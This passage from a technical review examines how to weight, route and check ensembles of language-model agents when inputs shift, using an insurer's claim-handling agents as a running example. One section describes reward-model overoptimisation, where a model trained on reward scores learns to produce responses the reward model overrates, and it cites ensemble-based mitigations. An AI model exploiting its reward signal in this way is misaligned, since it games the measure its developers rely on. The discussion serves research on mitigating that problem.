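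On TREC, the RSE combination beat all eight individual models at every level of shift. It averaged 74.1%, 2.8 points above the best individual model.

Adding duplicate models also had little effect on the fitted weights' accuracy. When Cetinkaya and colleagues added four near-copies of the strongest model to the TREC pool, the accuracy of the weights with the lowest average loss fell from 71.3% to 71.2%, and RSE's did not change. Unlike log-odds weighting, joint fitting does not have to count each copy as new evidence. Adding four models with badly scaled probabilities did more harm, lowering RSE's average on SST-5 from 40.3% to 38.5%.

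### Comments, headlines and a hidden letter

The differences were smaller on shifts that the researchers had not built themselves. On CivilComments, where the models had to label online comments as toxic or not, RSE scored 72.1%, the distributionally robust weights 70.6% and the weights with the lowest average loss 70.1%. The best single model scored 71.6%, so minimizing average loss did worse than using that model alone.

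Cetinkaya and colleagues also report each method's accuracy on the demographic group where it did worst. This is the accuracy the method would have if every comment mentioned that group, which would be an extreme change in the mix of subgroups. RSE scored 59.7%, ahead of the distributionally robust weights (57.7%) and the weights with the lowest average loss (56.8%). The best single model by this measure, Phi-3.5-mini, scored 58.6%.

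On the HuffPost headlines, with weights fitted on 2012–2015 and tested on 2016–2018, RSE scored 78.8%, the best single model 78.2% and the weights with the lowest average loss 78.1%. The distributionally robust weights, which are meant to protect against the worst case, scored lowest, at 76.3%. Accuracy showed little sign of falling over time, since every fitted method did better on headlines from 2018 than on those from 2016, but the later headlines may have been easier.

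Neither of these comparisons includes equal weights, so they cannot confirm that ordinary fitting beats equal weighting when the shift is natural. RSE's proof also does not cover them. Cetinkaya and colleagues suggest that RSE may help anyway because many kinds of shift raise the loss on some classes more than on others, and RSE evens out those losses. This conjecture is reasonable, but gains of half a point over the best single model support it only modestly.

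The largest gap between equal and fitted weights came from an artificial task, finding a letter among filler tokens. When the letter was moved from the end of the sequence to the middle, equal weights scored 48.6%, the weights with the lowest average loss 80.1%, and RSE 86.7%. An equal-weight vote scored 40.1%, and the best single model 79.3%. Most models lost track of the letter in the middle, but weights fitted on the easy version already favoured the models that did not. The researchers had left out a model that was resistant to this change, and a developer who included it might not have needed weights.

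Across these tests, the models' performance on familiar inputs gave some indication of which would cope with unfamiliar ones. One research group ran all the tests, using fairly small models that chose from short lists of answers. The insurer's agents have to read long files and may be larger, so they could behave differently.

### Weights that keep learning

Another approach is to let the weights change while the system runs. Tekin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that one model may be good at common-sense reasoning and another at science, so weights fitted for one task can become invalid when the task changes. Their system, RL-Focal, handles a stream of questions whose subject and difficulty vary over time.

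RL-Focal has two components, both trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions. The first chooses which models to use. Eight models can form 247 different teams of two or more, so this component learns to add and drop models as it goes instead of scoring every team. Its inputs include the current team and several measures of how much the models' recent errors overlap. The second component takes the chosen models' outputs and the rewards from recent questions as input, and produces the final answer.

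Both components receive the same reward. It is 1 if the final answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the reward is

−1 − α × (number of models used / number of models available),

where α is between 0 and 1. A wrong answer from a large team therefore costs more than a wrong answer from a small one, which pushes the system towards small teams.

Tekin and colleagues report that, across five benchmarks, RL-Focal improves on the best individual model by up to 8.48% and on five other ensemble methods by up to 3%, at an eighth of the cost. But its reward depends on the correct answer, so late or missing labels can cause errors in RL-Focal, as they can in Hedge. Its second component also takes recent rewards as input, so such labels could affect that component's decisions even after training ends.

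The design assumes that tasks arrive in runs, so a mathematics question is likely to follow another mathematics question. The last few results are then a good guide to how the models will do on the next question. If medical, luggage and cancellation claims arrive in random order, recent results mainly reflect how the models do on the overall mix and are little help with the current claim.

### When the system causes the shift itself

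Some of the earlier work on ensembles under shift concerned reward models. A reward model scores another language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train that model. The training changes the responses, so the reward model soon has to score text unlike its own training data. The model being trained can then learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates, a problem known as overoptimisation.

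Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously. One rule used the lowest score in the ensemble, and another subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the average. These rules almost eliminated overoptimisation when the system picked the best-scoring of many responses, and reduced it when the system trained a model on the scores.

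Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, finding that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar responses could give very different scores after the shift. Ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even so, some faults survived because every member shared them, and a second model trained on the ensemble's scores tends to exploit such faults. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs less computation, averaging the internal parameters of several reward models into one, and reported that it was more reliable under shift.

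*Good Enough is Better*, the short version of the work on RSE, lists reward modelling among the method's successful tests but gives no figures. The full paper omits that test, so it is unclear how well fitted weights perform in reward modelling.

### What routers gain on familiar questions

A router's weights depend on the input, so it can exploit differences between models that fixed weights average out. The possible gain depends on how often some models are right where others are wrong. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 14,469 questions about general knowledge, programming and expert-level subjects. All nine were right on 52.5% of the questions and all nine were wrong on 12.8%, so a router's choice could affect accuracy only on the remaining 34.7%.

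SharedTrunkNet, the router from Varshney and colleagues, runs each question through an open model and uses that model's hidden state, the internal numbers it computes before it starts to write, rather than classifying the question by its wording. A small network then estimates each candidate's chance of answering correctly. The open model need not be one of the candidates, so the method works for commercial models whose internals are closed. In its best result across several pools of models, SharedTrunkNet closed 46% of the gap between the strongest single model and the oracle accuracy. Each benchmark made up the same share of the test questions as of the training questions, so this result concerns familiar kinds of input.

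*SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) presents a router whose inputs a person can read. A separate model first answers 16 questions about each query, such as whether it needs mathematical reasoning, how many requirements the answer must meet, and how exact the answer must be. The model gives its answers as 40 probabilities, and a second program uses them to predict how well each of 20 small models will do on the query.

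On 15 familiar datasets this router scored 72.1%, while the best single model scored 68.8%. Most of the gain seems to come from recognising the general type of task, since a router given only a label such as "mathematics" or "code" scored 71.1%, achieving more than two thirds of the improvement. Picking the best model for each dataset in hindsight would have scored 73.9%. Oracle accuracy was much higher, at 91.9%, but some of that is luck, because with 20 models one will sometimes be right by chance.

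Perifanis and colleagues also routed among 13 leading models, and again the test data was the same kind the router was fitted on. Over five splits of the data, their router was 0.5% to 4.6% more accurate than GPT-5 alone in relative terms, with an average gain of 2.7%, but it did not reliably save money.

### Routers on tasks they have not seen

The harder test leaves a whole task out of the training data. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, using two collections of recorded answers. RouterBench has 34,771 prompts from seven sources, with answers from 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. SPROUT has 43,887 prompts from six sources, with answers from 13 somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o. They held out each source in turn, trained the routers on the rest, and tested them on the held-out source.

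They scored each choice by the quality of the answer minus a penalty for its price:

value = quality − λ × cost in dollars.

For example, if λ is 10, a correct answer that costs one cent is worth 0.9. The researchers used 13 values of λ, including zero. Their baseline answered every prompt with the single model that had the highest value on the training sources. This baseline is also a set of weights fitted on one kind of input and tested on another, with all the weight on one agent.

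When cost didn't count, no router beat the baseline on unfamiliar tasks. To beat it, a router must identify prompts on which the best model fails and a weaker one succeeds. Torti and colleagues note that some of these cases may be due to chance in sampling and might not recur if the models answered again. A penalty for cost makes the baseline easier to beat, because a router can then also gain by sending prompts to a cheaper model that answers them just as well.

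The results of SeLMRoute fit this pattern. Perifanis and colleagues first held out one dataset at a time, then one whole domain, such as all the mathematics or code. The table gives accuracy in per cent for routers with different information about the query. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

| What the router sees | Familiar data | New dataset | New domain |
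|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the 16 questions | 72.1 | 67.0 | 65.7 |
| Embedding | 71.2 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Word frequencies | 70.9 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Domain label | 71.1 | 65.9 | 65.6 |

Perifanis and colleagues report a result for the fixed choice only on familiar data, where the best single model, Qwen3-8B, scored 69.2% over all 11,481 queries. Its score should be the same in the test on new datasets, because that test covers the same queries and Qwen3-8B needs no training on them. If so, every router in the table did worse on new datasets than Qwen3-8B alone would have. This comparison slightly favors the fixed choice, because choosing Qwen3-8B as the best model required results from all 15 datasets, and a developer with only 14 might have picked another.

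In the last column, the 16 answers barely helped. A router given only a domain label did as well as the router with the answers, even though it cannot tell queries within a new domain apart. Knowing that a query needs exact, multi-step reasoning doesn't help without a record of how the candidates do on such reasoning in that domain.

### Why a router can fail where a fixed choice does not

A fixed choice of agent relies only on which agent is best overall in the reference data. A router also relies on a learned connection between an input's features and the agent that suits it, and that connection can stop holding even if the overall ranking of agents stays the same.

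Of two of the insurer's agents, A is right on 90% of medical claims and 70% of luggage claims, and B is right on 70% and 80%. If the two kinds are equally common, A alone is right 80% of the time, while a router that sends medical claims to A and luggage claims to B is right 85% of the time. The insurer then starts to receive claims for cancelled flights, on which A is right 80% of the time and B 65%. These claims mention airlines, airports and booking numbers, as luggage claims do, so the router sends them to B. The router is 15 points worse than A alone on these claims, and it is worse than A overall if they make up more than a quarter of the total.

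Torti and colleagues found this mechanism in a common type of router, which looks up the 100 training prompts whose embeddings are closest to the new prompt's and picks the model with the highest average value on them. The method works well on familiar data because about 95% of the neighbours on RouterBench and 97% on SPROUT come from the same source as the prompt. When that source is missing from the training prompts, a single other source supplies, on average, 78% of the neighbours on RouterBench and 84% on SPROUT. The source that supplied the most neighbours was rarely the one that would have best predicted the differences between models.

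Averaged over the 13 cost penalties, this router's value was slightly below the fixed choice's on both RouterBench (0.6615 versus 0.6618) and SPROUT (0.7529 versus 0.7575), so the detail in its training data gave it no advantage.

A fixed choice can also fail. If B were the better agent on cancelled flights, their resemblance to luggage claims would have led the router to the right answer, and A's good record would have been misleading. A router is still vulnerable to one more kind of change than a fixed choice is, and the experiments suggest that this kind is common when the task is new.

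### Better guides than the topic

The neighbours were misleading partly because they shared a topic with the new prompt but not a format. When Torti and colleagues allowed the router to use only neighbours with the same answer format, multiple-choice or free-form, its value rose to 0.6974 on RouterBench and 0.7584 on SPROUT. (The restriction also changed which sources the neighbours came from, so format may not deserve all the credit.)

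Replacing the embedding helped more. The researchers represented each prompt with a hidden state from a fairly small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and left the routing rule unchanged. The share of neighbours with the right format rose from 76% to nearly 100% on RouterBench and from 59% to 90% on SPROUT. A model that has learned to answer instructions may represent what kind of answer a prompt calls for, whereas an embedding model is trained to capture similarity of meaning.

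Torti and colleagues also tried a rule that they adapted from the theory of multiple sources. Mansour and colleagues had weighted each agent by the probability that the input came from that agent's home ground. Here a simple classifier estimates the probability that a prompt comes from each training source, and the router uses those probabilities to average the models' records:

estimated value of model m = p_1 V_1m + p_2 V_2m + … + p_F V_Fm,

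where p_f is the probability that the prompt comes from source f, and V_fm is model m's average value on that source. This avoids the need to estimate how probable a text is.

In the insurer's case, suppose that 84 of the 100 letters most similar to one about a cancelled flight concern luggage and 16 concern medical treatment. On these 100 letters, A's average accuracy is 0.732 and B's is 0.784, so the first type of router picks B. If the classifier puts the probability of luggage at only 0.6, the estimated accuracies are 0.78 for A and 0.76 for B, so the second type picks A. It switches to B only when the probability of luggage exceeds two thirds, so the rule helps only if the classifier is unsure enough about inputs it has not seen before.

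The table shows the average value over the 13 cost penalties on held-out tasks.

| Router | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Neighbours by embedding | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Neighbours by hidden state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Weighted sources, embedding | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| Weighted sources, hidden state | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |
| SharedTrunkNet | 0.6949 | 0.7829 |

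The last row shows an independent test of Varshney and colleagues' method on unfamiliar tasks, with some changes to suit the new scoring. The method did better than the simpler routers on SPROUT but worse on RouterBench. The RouterBench figures for hidden states are slightly less trustworthy because Torti and colleagues chose which layer of the model to read after exploring that dataset.

Some of the improvement came from better predictions of cost, not from more accurate answers. The researchers tested this by using hidden states to predict either cost or quality and keeping the embedding for the other prediction. On RouterBench, better cost predictions alone raised the value from 0.6615 to 0.6965, while better quality predictions alone raised it only to 0.6754. On SPROUT, quality predictions helped more, giving 0.7709 compared with 0.7560 for cost. An insurer that cares about correct decisions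 and pays little for each query would therefore see less benefit than the table shows. The held-out tasks were mostly exam questions, mathematics problems and short programming exercises, and none required an agent to work through a long task with tools.

It would help if a router could detect the queries it was likely to get wrong. Perifanis and colleagues tried this by measuring the uncertainty in the answers to their 16 questions about what a query requires. On familiar data, this uncertainty ranked the likely errors slightly better than the router's own confidence did. They then fixed a cut-off on familiar data and had the router refuse any query from new domains whose uncertainty exceeded it. The router refused only 3% of the queries, and its accuracy on the rest was 65.4%, compared with 65.3% without refusals. Uncertainty about what a query requires can be low even when the router has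 no evidence about which model can meet those requirements.

A developer can check for this weakness before deployment using existing data. The insurer could leave out all its luggage claims, train the router on the other claims, and then test on the luggage claims both the router and the agent that did best on the others. It could repeat this for each other kind of claim. A random split would not reveal the problem, because it puts every kind of claim in both the training and test sets.

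## Experiments that estimate reliability without correct answers

An insurer that leaves one kind of claim out of its tests can see how its weights might fail on something new. It still needs better weights when new kinds of claims arrive, but nobody has labelled those claims yet. Without labels, it can compare the agents' answers, look at how confident each agent is, and run the same agent again to see whether its answer changes.

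### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Suppose two independent agents answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies x_i and x_j. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = x_i x_j + (1 − x_i)(1 − x_j),

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2x_i − 1)(2x_j − 1).

Suppose agents A and B agree on 74% of claims, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2x_A − 1)² = 0.64, where x_A is A's accuracy, so A's accuracy is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C, without checking any of the claims.

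The square root could also be negative, because accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The developer therefore has to assume that the agents are mostly better than chance. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* that this ambiguity disappears on questions with three or more options, because the rate at which three agents give the same answer determines the sign. Their proof requires the agents' errors to be independent and at least three agents to differ from chance.

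### The Dawid–Skene model

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for estimating reliability without correct answers in 1979. In their model, each question has an unknown right answer, and each observer, here an agent, has a table of error rates that gives the chance of each report for each right answer. A simpler version gives each agent a single accuracy. The method, called expectation-maximisation (EM), uses the current accuracies to calculate how probable each answer is, then uses those probabilities as a provisional answer key to recalculate the accuracies, and repeats.

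Suppose the insurer's three agents judge ten new claims. They all agree on five, C dissents alone on three, B dissents alone on one, and A dissents alone on one. Start by guessing that every agent has accuracy 0.7 and that both answers are equally likely. When all three agree, their answer is right with probability

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.927.

When they split two to one, the majority's answer is right with probability 0.7. An agent's new accuracy is the average probability of the answers it gave:

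A and B: (5 × 0.927 + 4 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.774

C: (5 × 0.927 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.694

With these accuracies, the probability of the majority's answer on the three claims where C dissents rises from 0.70 to 0.84, which lowers the estimate of C's accuracy further in the next round. The estimates settle near 0.89 for A and B and 0.63 for C, so C's log-odds weight is about a quarter of A's or B's. With only three agents and two options, these weights change how sure the insurer should be of each answer but not the answers themselves.

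### Three rules that use pairs of agents

Ai and colleagues' Optimal Weight rule needs each agent's accuracy, and they propose two ways to estimate it without labels. OW-L finds the accuracies that best fit how often each pair of agents gives each combination of answers, assuming the agents are independent. OW-I combines the agents' answers by another rule, treats the combined answers as correct, and estimates each agent's accuracy as the share of questions on which its answer matches the combined one.

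That other rule is Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP). It adapts a method that Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed for human crowds in 2017, which picks the answer that gets more votes than expected. For language models, the expected vote is based on how often one agent gives an answer when another agent has given a particular answer. The original method does worse than an equal-weight vote here because agreement between two reliable agents is expected and so gets no credit. ISP instead calculates the expected vote as if every agent had given a different answer from the one it gave. Agreement between reliable agents is then higher than expected, so it gets extra credit.

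In one example, four agents answer yes-or-no questions. Two are always right and two guess. If both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. ISP predicts 1.67 votes for the right answer and 2.33 for the wrong one, so it picks the right answer, which got more votes than predicted. The original rule's predictions are reversed, so it picks the wrong answer.

On questions with two options, ISP is equivalent to a weighted vote in which agent j's weight is 1 plus the average of (2x_i − 1)(2x_j − 1) over the other agents i. If no agent is worse than chance, every weight lies between 1 and 2. ISP then never changes the result of an equal-weight vote among three agents, and among four it can only break two-to-two ties. In Ai and colleagues' simulation of four agents, ISP scored about 5 points higher than the equal-weight vote on two-option questions, but the equal-weight vote broke ties by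 coin toss.

The researchers then tested teams of four real models. In UltraFeedback, the task is to choose the better of two responses, and ARMMAN is the task about mothers dropping out of a health programme. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the strongest team (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4).

| Rule | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight vote | 72.2 | 89.3 | 85.2 |
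| Dawid–Skene | 73.1 | 90.1 | 85.5 |
| ISP | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| OW-L | 73.7 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| OW-I | 73.7 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Best single model | 73.1 | 91.0 | 85.3 |

The gains over the equal-weight vote are 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points and are usually larger for teams with weaker members. Across 16 teams and three datasets, OW-L beat the equal-weight vote in 47 of 48 cases, and OW-I beat it in 46.

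The exceptions are all on ARMMAN, where the two estimators sometimes differed sharply. For a team of three weak models and Phi-4, OW-L scored 84.3%, the equal-weight vote 70.1% and OW-I 68.5%. OW-L scored exactly 84.30% with four different teams that included Phi-4, so it had probably given Phi-4 more weight than the other three models combined. OW-I did not, because it took its provisional answers from a rule that stays close to the majority. Without labels, a developer could not have been sure which of the two sets of weights to use.

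Adding more agents didn't help either. With all eight models, the better of the two estimators scored 72.4% on UltraFeedback, 88.6% on MMLU and 85.1% on ARMMAN, lower on every dataset than with only the four strong models. A rule with the right weights could have avoided this drop by giving the extra models zero weight.

Ai and colleagues estimated the accuracies from the same questions they then answered. An insurer could do the same with each new batch of claims, so the test is realistic in that respect. But Ai and colleagues did not compare the new weights with weights fitted on another dataset, so their results cannot show how much an insurer would gain by replacing outdated weights.

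### A later test with nine small models

Rozza and colleagues applied the single-accuracy version of Dawid–Skene to nine models with up to 3 billion parameters. The 1,560 questions came from MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), and two multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. They estimated the weights from the models' answers to half the questions and tested them on the other half, over ten random splits. They also varied what each model supplied. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

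| What each model supplies | Equal weights | Weights from labels | Weights from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| Most frequent of eight answers | 63.1 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| Shares of all eight answers | 71.4 | 76.2 | 76.9 |

The best single model scored 75.0%. Weights from agreement did about as well as weights from labels, and the 0.7-point difference in the last row could be due to chance. They also beat the equal-weight average by 5.5 points. The models' accuracies ranged from 24% to 75%, so weighting could help much more than it would in a team of similar models. Rozza and colleagues also tested OW-L and OW-I on the multiple-choice questions, using one answer per model. These scored 71.3% and 71.6%, compared with 72.4% for EM, and these differences could also be due to chance.

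The arithmetic problems are the closest this test comes to an unfamiliar kind of input. They made up under 8% of the questions, and the models ranked very differently on them than on the rest. OLMo-2-1B was the best model at arithmetic (74%) but scored only 38% on multiple choice. Qwen2.5-3B, the best model overall, scored 58% at arithmetic. Compared with equal weights, weights estimated on the whole mix raised accuracy by 4.7 to 6.8 points on the multiple-choice sources but by only 1.5 points on arithmetic.

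Estimating separate weights for each task raised overall accuracy from 76.9% to 77.3%. The researchers do not say which tasks improved. If the whole gain came from arithmetic, accuracy there rose by about five percentage points, so re-estimating the weights could matter a good deal for a rare kind of input. The researchers also knew which task each question belonged to, whereas an insurer may not notice when a new kind of claim arrives.

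EM can also converge on the wrong reliability estimates. In one variant, Rozza and colleagues counted each model's eight answers as a single piece of evidence. The estimates collapsed for 58 of the 84 possible teams of three, and average accuracy on those teams was 15.8%. The algorithm had rated every model as worse than chance, so it treated each model's vote as evidence against the answer it supported. To detect these failures without labels, the researchers flagged any team for which the system's answers matched the most common answer on less than 40% of questions. This check caught 54 of the 58 collapses and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 26 teams.

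With all eight answers counted separately, no team collapsed from the standard starting point. Teams of three then beat the equal-weight average in 79% of cases, by 2.1 points on average, but scored 0.7 points less than their best member. Weights estimated from agreement are therefore less certain to help a small team like the insurer's than the full team of nine.

### When most agents share an error

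All these methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, so shared errors make agents seem more accurate than they are. On the multiple-choice questions, OW-L overestimated the nine models' accuracies by an average of 0.14 and OW-I by 0.10. This did little harm to the weights because both methods still ranked the models almost correctly. Shared errors do much more harm when the agents making them outnumber the one that is right.

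Suppose the insurer's new policy covers cancellations due to strikes. Agents A and B still apply the old wording, while C applies the new one. Of ten new claims, six are ordinary and all three agents judge them correctly. The other four involve strikes, and A and B wrongly refuse them. The true accuracies are 0.6 for A and B and 1.0 for C.

EM starts with 0.7 for every agent, as before. After one round, its estimates are 0.84 for A and B and 0.68 for C. After more rounds, they approach 1.0 for A and B and 0.6 for C, the reverse of the true accuracies. OW-L gives the same estimates because A and B always agree and C agrees with each of them 60% of the time. OW-I does too, because the majority decides every claim. These methods fail because they assume that the agents err independently. Two independent agents with accuracy 0.6 would disagree on 48% of claims, but A and B never disagree, so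 the methods estimate their accuracy as 1.0.

If last year's tests had put C's accuracy at 0.9 and A's and B's at 0.7, the old weights would have let C decide alone, and the system would have judged all ten claims correctly. Re-estimating the weights lowers the system's accuracy to 60%. As in the general argument about rules without labels, the insurer cannot detect this drop from the unlabelled answers, because they would be the same if A and B were right and C were wrong.

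Ai and colleagues studied a milder form of this problem on the 13,886 MMLU questions for which at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. The equal-weight vote was right on 17% of these questions, and OW-L was right on only 25%. Estimated weights can thus recover some answers from a wrong majority when the dissenting agent has been reliable on many other questions.

Modeling shared errors is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to do well. Rozza and colleagues allowed each question to have a "lure", a wrong answer that several models might give. With eight answers per model, this lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

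### An agent's own confidence

An agent's confidence can vary from one input to the next, so it might show when the agent is unreliable on a particular claim. A common measure of confidence is the entropy of the agent's probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one answer. An agent that gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33, and one that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67. A rule that weights agents by the inverse of entropy gives the first agent about twice the weight, even if its preferred answer is wrong, because entropy measures only how concentrated the probabilities are. When a confident agent disagrees with the others, its entropy can be the same whether it has noticed something they missed or is mistaken.

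Confidence weighting also needs agents whose confidence differs in useful ways. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained ensembles of language models with several methods meant to make the members learn different things, and measured their loss on out-of-distribution text. None of these ensembles did significantly better than random ensembles trained without the methods. To compare weighting schemes on such text, Yunis started from ensembles whose training had singled out tokens by their entropy, expecting their members to differ more than those of the random ensembles.

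CORE, a method from Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, combines confidence with agreement while the models are generating text. At each token, it compares each model's probabilities with the average over all the models. If a model's probability for a token differs from the average by δ, CORE multiplies it by exp(−δ/0.5). It then gives each model the weight

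(sum of these factors over the whole vocabulary) / (entropy of the model's probabilities).

As written, the formula depends mostly on entropy because its sum is nearly the same for every model. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them get almost no probability from any model.

The multiplying factor penalizes a model that is the only one to be right. Suppose three models give the correct token probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.37, so CORE multiplies the first model's probability by 0.34 and the other two models' probabilities by 0.59. CORE exempts the model whose vocabulary the others' tokens have to match. It uses the factor because large gaps from the average often come from wrongly matched tokens rather than real disagreement.

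CORE raised average scores on six benchmarks by 1.3 points for teams of two and 2.8 points for teams of three. For teams of three, the gain was 6.4 points when the system matched tokens between models by similar spelling, but only 0.5 points when it used a learned matching. Much of the benefit seems to come from repairing bad matches rather than from recognising reliable models. On MMLU, no version of CORE with three models did as well as InternLM2.5 alone. Zeng and colleagues also used scores on each benchmark to choose the best models for it, which a developer without labels could not do.

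To use confidence for anything beyond ranking answers, a developer needs it to be calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The combined system of Rozza and colleagues had an average confidence of 99.1% but an accuracy of only 76.9%, partly because it treated eight samples from one model as eight independent pieces of evidence. A developer can correct overconfidence using labelled data, but the correction may fail when the mix of inputs changes. For example, an agent's "covered" verdicts might be right 90% of the time when half of all claims are covered. If only a fifth are covered and the agent behaves exactly as before, those verdicts are right only 69% of the time.

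Asking an agent how sure it is gives mixed results. Researchers often score such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, asked three models to rate their confidence after answering questions with search tools, and the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.55. In *DiscoUQ*, where the agents answered without tools, stated confidence averaged 0.72, though counting votes did better (0.77).

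### Running the same agent again

An agent that gives different answers to the same input is showing uncertainty, whatever confidence it reports. Mehta ran agents based on four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents. The agents could search for documents, read them and submit an answer. The table gives percentage accuracy for one run, for a majority vote of three runs, and for the questions on which all three runs agreed.

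| Model | One run | Vote of three | All three agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Voting barely helped, because an agent that starts with a bad search tends to reach the same wrong answer each time. Refusing to answer when the runs disagreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of refusing, because the refused questions still need answers. Refusing also discards many correct answers. Based on the figures for Claude, the vote of three would have been right on about 73% of the refused questions.

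Gemini was the exception. Its three runs agreed with each other more often than any other model's, but when they agreed, their answer was wrong more than a quarter of the time. A developer who looked only at the rate of agreement would have thought Gemini was the most reliable of the four models.

The rule has no fitted threshold that could go out of date, but how well agreement indicates correctness can still change with the inputs. Mehta separately examined the 36 hardest questions, on which the models' average accuracy was below 40%. In 61 cases, a model took at most two different sequences of actions over its ten runs on one of these questions, and in 52 of those cases its usual answer was marked wrong. About 30% of those 52 answers were correct but worded differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", which leaves about 36 consistent errors. A high error rate is expected on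 questions chosen for their difficulty, but if a shift brought the insurer many claims this hard, most of the answers its agents repeated consistently would be wrong.

A second experiment used 50 programming tasks. The four models ranked in the same order by how much their run lengths varied, so variability may be a fairly stable trait of a model. Mehta had success rates for only ten of those tasks, too few to tell whether agreement between runs also identified the right solutions.

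### Reading the arguments instead of counting votes

Two votes of three to two can deserve very different levels of trust. In one, the minority may have overlooked a clause that the majority quotes. In the other, the minority may be the only agents that found it. *DiscoUQ* describes a way to use this information, tested with five copies of Qwen3.5-27B in different roles. Whenever the vote is not unanimous, the same model reads all five arguments and scores them on six features:

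- how much evidence the two sides share
- how much new information the minority brings
- how strong the minority's argument is
- how certain the majority sounds
- how complex the reasoning is
- how early the two sides part ways

A logistic regression, fitted on questions with known answers, uses these scores and the vote count to estimate the probability that the majority is right, but it never changes the answer.

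On four benchmarks with 2,750 questions in total, the regression had an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the vote count and 0.79 for a model that read all the arguments and gave its own answer and confidence. On the most divided votes, that model did better than the regression (0.74 against 0.71), perhaps because the regression's six scores leave out details that matter when the agents are evenly split.

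*DiscoUQ* also includes a test of transfer to new data, in which the regression learned from three benchmarks and was scored on the fourth.

| AUROC on | Vote count | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.679 |
| MMLU | 0.841 | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.798 | 0.867 | 0.856 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.801 |

The regression kept most of its advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks and beat the vote count on all four. The link between a weak counterargument and a correct majority may be similar across subjects, unlike an agent's accuracy. However, all four benchmarks use short questions with fixed options, and AUROC measures only whether the ranking of answers transfers, so a cut-off such as "accept anything above 90%" could still accept too many wrong answers on new data. When the vote is unanimous, there is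 no minority argument to score, so the method has little evidence to use in the cases where a shared error is hardest to detect.

### When to hand a case to a person

These signals are more useful for deciding which answers to trust than for finding better ones. A system can abstain when it is unsure, which in a business like the insurer's usually means sending the case to a person (escalation). If a review costs £20 and a wrong decision costs £100, a review that reliably finds the right answer is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 20%.

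Suppose an insurer has claims as hard as the HotpotQA questions and an agent like Claude. It runs the agent three times on each claim, accepts the answer if all three runs agree, and sends the other claims to a reviewer. By Mehta's figures, the reviewer would check 38 of every 100 claims and catch about 10 errors, since about 27% of those answers would be wrong. Another 7 or 8 errors would go unnoticed, because 12% of the accepted answers would also be wrong. With an agent like Gemini, even the answers on which the runs agreed would be too unreliable to accept, because 27% of them were wrong. The insurer can only find out which agent its own resembles by checking some accepted answers.

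Better signals reduce the number of reviews. On MMLU, the regression in *DiscoUQ* let the system answer 66% of questions at 95% accuracy, compared with 40% using the vote count. On TruthfulQA, the shares were 78% and 57%. Each regression was fitted on the same benchmark used to test it, so these figures may be too high for new inputs.

Escalation also produces labels, and these are especially useful for setting weights because weights matter only when agents disagree. In the strike claims example, the insurer would send a reviewer the four claims on which C disagreed with A and B. The reviewer would side with C every time, which would be good evidence against the weights EM had estimated.

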